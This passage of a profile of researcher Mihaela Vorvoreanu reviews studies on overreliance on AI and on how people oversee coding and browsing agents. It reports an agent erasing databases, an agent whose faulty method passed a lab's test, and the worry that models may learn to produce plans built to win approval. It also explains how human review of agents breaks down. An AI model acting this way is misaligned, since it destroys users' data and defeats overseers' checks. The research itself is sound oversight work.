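In *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (2025), Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues turned the barriers into three goals for designers: create realistic mental models, signal to users when to verify, and make verification easier. The goals form the second half of Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, which Passi, Vorvoreanu and others wrote for product teams. In the first half, a team works out how likely overreliance is and how much harm it could do.

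For example, a team might be building an AI tool that summarises supplier contracts for a company's purchasing staff, and one summary might leave out a clause that renews the contract automatically. The team would first ask what mistakes the tool makes, how often it makes them and how easily users can spot them. A missing clause is hard to spot, and if omissions are rare, users may stop looking for them. The team would then ask what a missed clause could cost and who the users are, since people who are new to a job or know little about AI are more likely to rely on it too much. Finally, it would imagine the headline if things went wrong, perhaps one about a firm paying for another year of software nobody uses.

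To give users a realistic mental model, the tool could explain on first use that it writes the summaries itself and sometimes leaves out clauses. This applies HAX guidelines 1, 2 and 11, which call for making clear what a system can do, how well it does it and why it did what it did.

The team might highlight words the model was unsure of, to show people when to verify. The evidence for this is mixed. Passi and colleagues report that such highlights more than doubled people's accuracy in an experiment on researching cars, but did not help programmers in another. The programmers did benefit from highlights on code they were likely to need to edit. In the contract tool, highlights also can't flag a missing clause, because there are no words to highlight. The tool could instead display the question, "What happens when this contract ends?" Researchers call an interruption like this a cognitive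 forcing function, because it makes people stop and think. But it takes effort and may make people doubt good summaries.

The tool could make verification easier by linking each sentence of the summary to the clause it came from and showing which clauses the summary doesn't cover. An explanation helps most when it is easier to check than the answer. When a system's answer is that a maze has a way through, for example, a line drawn along the route lets a person confirm it at a glance. In one experiment that Passi and colleagues describe, background information reduced people's agreement with wrong answers from 61% to 47%.

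But this remedy can backfire. The same synthesis describes people who were convinced by explanations that contained contradictions and fabrications. Microsoft warns in the framework that merely including sources can make users trust an output more. A buyer might see twelve links in a contract summary, open none of them, and check the summary less than she would have without them.

The team therefore has to test its design with users. It could give them summaries, some with known omissions, and measure how many omissions they find, how many good summaries they reject, and how long they take. The framework is useful mainly because it shows teams what to look for and requires this testing. It doesn't supply a design known to work, and its authors say that overreliance "isn't a solved problem".

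### What later studies found

Research since then supports that caution. Three of Vorvoreanu's co-authors on the medical study, Kim, Q. Vera Liao and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, worked with two other researchers on a 2025 experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, so the risk that Microsoft describes doesn't always occur. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent, presumably because they noticed the contradiction.

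*To rely or not to rely?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images, first alone and then with a language model's advice. The three remedies it tested reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions, a warning might make the first user more suspicious of every answer, so that she rejects 12 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 8 but accepts only 56 of the 80 right ones. Her overreliance would fall, but her score would also drop from 80 to 68. A company that reported only the fall in overreliance could present the warning as a success.

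In their review, Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies with positive effects on appropriate reliance, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect. The studies are hard to compare because they use different measures. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies reviewed, and seven studies used simulated AI. A remedy might fail with novices on a made-up task but help an accountant with a real one, or the reverse.

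Overreliance is even harder to measure with chatbots, because a conversation has no single moment when the user accepts or rejects advice. Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking how much of a model's text remains in the user's final draft, how its influence builds over a conversation, and whether the user achieved what she wanted, sometimes checking weeks later. They concede that the evidence of harm from overreliance on language models consists mostly of isolated cases, which they say is partly because good measures are lacking. The lack of good measures is a reason to develop better ones, but it doesn't show that the harm is widespread.

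They also argue that better AI will not eliminate the problem, because a more capable system's errors are more convincing. This is plausible, but fewer errors also mean fewer chances to be misled. Someone who accepts every answer is much better off with a system that is wrong once in 100 answers than with one that is wrong 20 times. Whether they should still check the answers depends on how much harm that one error would do and how long it would take to find.

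## What does she work on and argue for now?

Vorvoreanu is a principal applied scientist at Microsoft and also teaches in the University of Washington's Master of Science in Technology Innovation, according to the May 2026 profile from Global Innovation Exchange. Older pages, such as Arora's *Why UX Designers are the Driving Force Behind Responsible AI* (2023), give her earlier title of director at Aether. Her title changed at an unknown date between two of Microsoft's yearly summaries of research on work. *Microsoft New Future of Work Report 2024* (Butler, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2024) lists her as a director, and *Microsoft New Future of Work Report 2025* (Butler, Jaffe and colleagues, December 2025) lists her as a principal applied scientist. Neither edition mentions Aether beside her name, so it isn't clear whether she still works with the group.

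She is one of the 2025 edition's 11 editors and more than 50 authors. It summarises research from Microsoft and elsewhere on how AI is changing work, and it emphasises teams more than the previous edition, which focused on individual productivity. The editors present it as the contributors' views, not Microsoft's. Because it has so many contributors, readers can infer little from it about Vorvoreanu's own views. Her own recent research is about AI agents.

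### How developers oversee coding agents

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools, with limited human direction. A chatbot might suggest some code, whereas a coding agent edits the files, runs the program and tries again if it fails. Its mistakes can therefore do damage before anyone has checked its work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) mention an agent from the company Replit that erased databases.

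The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but researchers had mostly written about how oversight should work or tested it on artificial tasks. The three researchers wanted to know how people oversee AI in practice. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom used agents every day and 13 of whom had been programming for at least seven years. Dhanorkar and Passi analysed the transcripts and found four forms of oversight.

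Developers can start overseeing an agent before they give it a task, which the researchers call a priori control. For example, a developer who wants an agent to add discount codes to an online shop might first write a file of standing instructions that explains how the shop's code is organised, and put the customer records on a list of things the agent may not delete. Participants varied in how much of this they did. One constantly improved his instruction file, while another used the default settings. Several felt they had little control over how an agent worked.

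Next she asks the agent to draft a plan and sees that it would let a customer combine any number of codes. She corrects this and splits the work into pieces she can test separately, such as checking that a code is valid and calculating the new price. If the agent still gets it wrong, she may write the crucial lines herself, as one participant did. The hard part of this process, called co-planning, is deciding how much to spell out. She has to tell the agent that the shop never discounts gift cards, but if she has to explain everything, she might as well write the code herself.

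While the agent works, she can watch its log and stop it if it starts rewriting the payment page. Participants rarely monitored agents in real time like this. Some noticed trouble indirectly, such as when a run took unusually long. One had found that correcting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, so he would stop it, improve the prompt and start again.

Afterwards, the developer compares the changed files with the old ones, runs tests and tries an expired code at the checkout. Participants talked most about this last form, post hoc review. It is slow partly because the reviewer didn't write the code. One participant struggled to make a change as small as a font size. When the agent fixes one problem, the developer has to review everything again in case it has changed something else. How thoroughly people reviewed depended on the product. One participant approved every line that went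 into a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

Earlier research had focused on monitoring and review. The interviews suggest that experienced users put a lot of effort into preventing mistakes, though the clear sequence of stages partly reflects the questions, which asked separately about what people did before, during and after a run. Dhanorkar and colleagues partly accept the objection that writing instructions and plans is just good software engineering, but they report that participants sometimes did it specifically to prevent failures they had seen before.

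### Four shortcuts in review

The agents produced more code than the developers could comfortably read, so the developers took shortcuts. One was to treat the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. For example, if the plan limited each discount code to one use, a developer would assume that the finished program enforced the limit.

Another was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct. This is reasonable if the tests are good, but an agent that failed to handle expired codes in the feature may also fail to test for them. One participant thought people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests.

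Developers also skimmed summaries, lists of functions or a diagram they had asked the agent to draw, and trusted that anything seriously wrong would stand out.

They also trusted agents more when the work was unfamiliar. One participant had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had read every line and "they looked legit". This seems the most worrying shortcut, because people rely on the agent most when they are least able to judge it.

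During the analysis, Dhanorkar and Passi at first disagreed about whether the shortcuts were risky or just a way of coping. They agreed to call them "imperfect-yet-necessary". The published study leaves open which shortcuts developers should accept, and the interviews aren't enough to decide, because nobody checked the participants' code for errors they had missed.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers, who had trouble recruiting elsewhere because of confidentiality agreements. Most participants worked at firms with generous AI budgets, so cost hardly affected how they used agents. The study's most important limit is that the tasks were small. On serious products, participants usually gave agents jobs that took from a few dozen seconds to a minute, which may be why they so rarely watched an agent at work. A few runs on prototypes or by advanced users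 lasted 15 to 25 minutes.

Agents have since moved on to much longer work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the task length, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which an agent fails half the time. For GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the newest agents were approaching the limits of the test. These figures describe a task's difficulty, not how long an agent runs, so they aren't directly comparable with the one-minute jobs in the interviews. But they suggest that participants were giving agents smaller tasks than the agents could often have handled, and that keeping tasks small was a way of keeping control. A developer who hands over two days' work gives up that protection, because the plan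 is longer, there is more code to skim, and an early mistake has more time to spread.

### A better display, and more confidence

Microsoft researchers have also tested whether a better display helps people catch an agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Its co-authors include Saleema Amershi, who had led the work on the 18 guidelines, but not Vorvoreanu. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and shows a log of its steps.

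In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent didn't find the youth price and estimated it instead, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People did worst with a flowchart of its steps, recognizing only 39% of wrong answers as wrong, compared with 65% when they had a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which resembles the developers' habit of judging the work by the plan. The tasks differed between displays, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

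In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the evidence in the agent's log and compared this version with the old display. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
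| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors faster, but they didn't find any more of them, and they were more confident when they missed one. With so few participants, even the time saving could be due to chance. The researchers also wrote the checklists by hand, and participants could search the web, which may have made the results for the displays more similar. Still, a company that asked users only how confident they felt would have concluded that the new display was a clear improvement.

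### Passi's case against relying on a human in the loop

Passi has drawn stronger conclusions about oversight in work without Vorvoreanu. In September 2025, Passi argued in *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem* that effective human oversight of agents was not currently feasible. Passi works at Microsoft as a contracted AI researcher, according to Data & Society (2026), a research institute where Passi is an affiliate.

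In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) develop the argument with fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Companies often promise safety through a "human in the loop", a person who supervises the system and can step in. Passi and Singh argue that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. To intervene in time, people need to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing and have real control over it. Passi and Singh think the companies that build agents concentrate on the pause button because it is easier to provide than these other conditions.

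In one case from the laboratory, an agent reached a correct answer by a faulty method. The researchers asked it to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the laboratory's test. The team noticed the error only when it examined how the agent had worked.

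But those scientists were testing agents and had time to look. Passi and Singh describe another system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Few users would read all that, so Passi and Singh want builders to let people click on part of an answer and see the steps behind it. Organisations that use agents should decide in advance who can stop the agents, and give those people time and training, so that users aren't blamed for failures they had little chance of preventing.

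In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add that overseeing agents weakens the skills it requires. Someone who approves requests all day pays less attention to each one, and a programmer who no longer writes code gets worse at judging it. If companies then train their models on users' approvals, a tired reviewer's approval counts the same as a careful one's, and the models may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve without careful review.

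Mitchell and colleagues address the possibility that people might adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. The first argument is stronger. They also cite the developer interviews as evidence that people become distant from code they didn't write, but a single interview can't show that anyone's skills have declined.

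Their remedies include having reviewers regularly do the work without AI and planting known errors to see whether the reviewers catch them. Planted errors would provide the evidence that interviews can't, but they are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Butler and colleagues cite research showing that monitoring often increases stress and erodes trust unless workers help decide what their employer measures.

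Vorvoreanu is not an author of any of these three works. Passi and Singh thank her for comments on early versions of the research paper behind their work, which doesn't mean she agrees with it. In her own published work she makes a narrower argument, that developers can't supervise everything an agent does, so they settle for oversight that is good enough, and that better tools could help them.

### Autonomy first

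In her interview with Global Innovation Exchange, Vorvoreanu talked mostly about values. Her draft syllabus began with fairness, but she decided to start instead with human autonomy and agency, meaning people's ability to think and decide for themselves. She doesn't object to all delegation, and pointed out that people happily leave the dishes to a dishwasher. But she worries that people who delegate critical thinking or ethical decisions may become "less human".

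She also planned to spend much more of her teaching on discussion and debate. Decisions in a company come out of arguments between people with different backgrounds, and she said she used to underestimate the importance of being able to influence them. She has little interest in teaching technical skills, which she thinks go out of date in two weeks.

Her main complaint about the industry is that companies release AI that doesn't work properly because they want to get it out fast. She compared this to a carmaker in such a hurry that it leaves out the steering wheel, and argued that nobody would accept such a car.

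In 2024, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues argued in *UX Matters* that preventing AI failures takes UX work. They imagine a hospital that buys an AI system to recommend treatments, a scenario they say was inspired by true events. Some clinicians resist the system because it adds to their workload. Others are so impressed that they accept its recommendations even when they are wrong, and patients suffer, especially women, for whom the system performs worse. They argue that UX researchers could have asked clinicians and patients what they needed before the vendor chose its data and measures of success, and that designers could have fitted the system into clinicians' routines and made overreliance less likely.

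The scenario illustrates what UX staff could contribute, but it isn't evidence that they would have prevented the harm. They would need to study patients, who never touch the product, as well as the clinicians who use it. A better interface alone would not make the recommendations more accurate for women, so UX staff would also need enough influence to change the data or delay the release.

### Is responsible AI good AI?

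Vorvoreanu tells businesses that a company that harms too many of its customers will have nobody left to buy its product. "Responsible AI is good AI," she told Global Innovation Exchange. This argument works well when the person harmed is also the person paying. For example, a shop whose coding agent keeps breaking the checkout will look for another agent.

It works less well in the hospital, because the hospital is the customer but the patients get the wrong treatment. If the system saves money and nobody compares results for women and men, the hospital may go on buying it for years. The same goes for a tool that screens job applications, because the employer pays for it and a good candidate it rejects can't cancel the contract.

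The comparison with cars has the same weakness. A missing steering wheel endangers the driver, who would notice it before buying the car. Many harms from AI are more like exhaust fumes, which mostly harm other people and which carmakers did not clean up just because drivers asked.

One can still read her slogan as a statement about quality. A system that recommends worse treatment for women seems to be a bad medical product, whoever pays for it, but the company that sells it won't necessarily lose sales. Lawsuits and bad publicity may hurt the company if someone discovers the harm and can trace it to the system.

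When Global Innovation Exchange asked how people outside traditional tech culture could influence the field, Vorvoreanu recommended finding like-minded people and organising "collective resistance", because one voice is easily lost. She also pointed to AI regulation, which people can influence by voting and joining public debate. These are better answers to the hospital problem than her business argument, which relies on customers. A regulator can require tests on women even if the hospital doesn't ask for them. She didn't say which rules she would support.

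Vorvoreanu has said that some days she feels the fight for responsible AI can't be won, though she is convinced it is worth fighting.

She takes no position on catastrophic AI risks, such as human extinction, in that interview or in the oversight study, so neither shows what she thinks about them.
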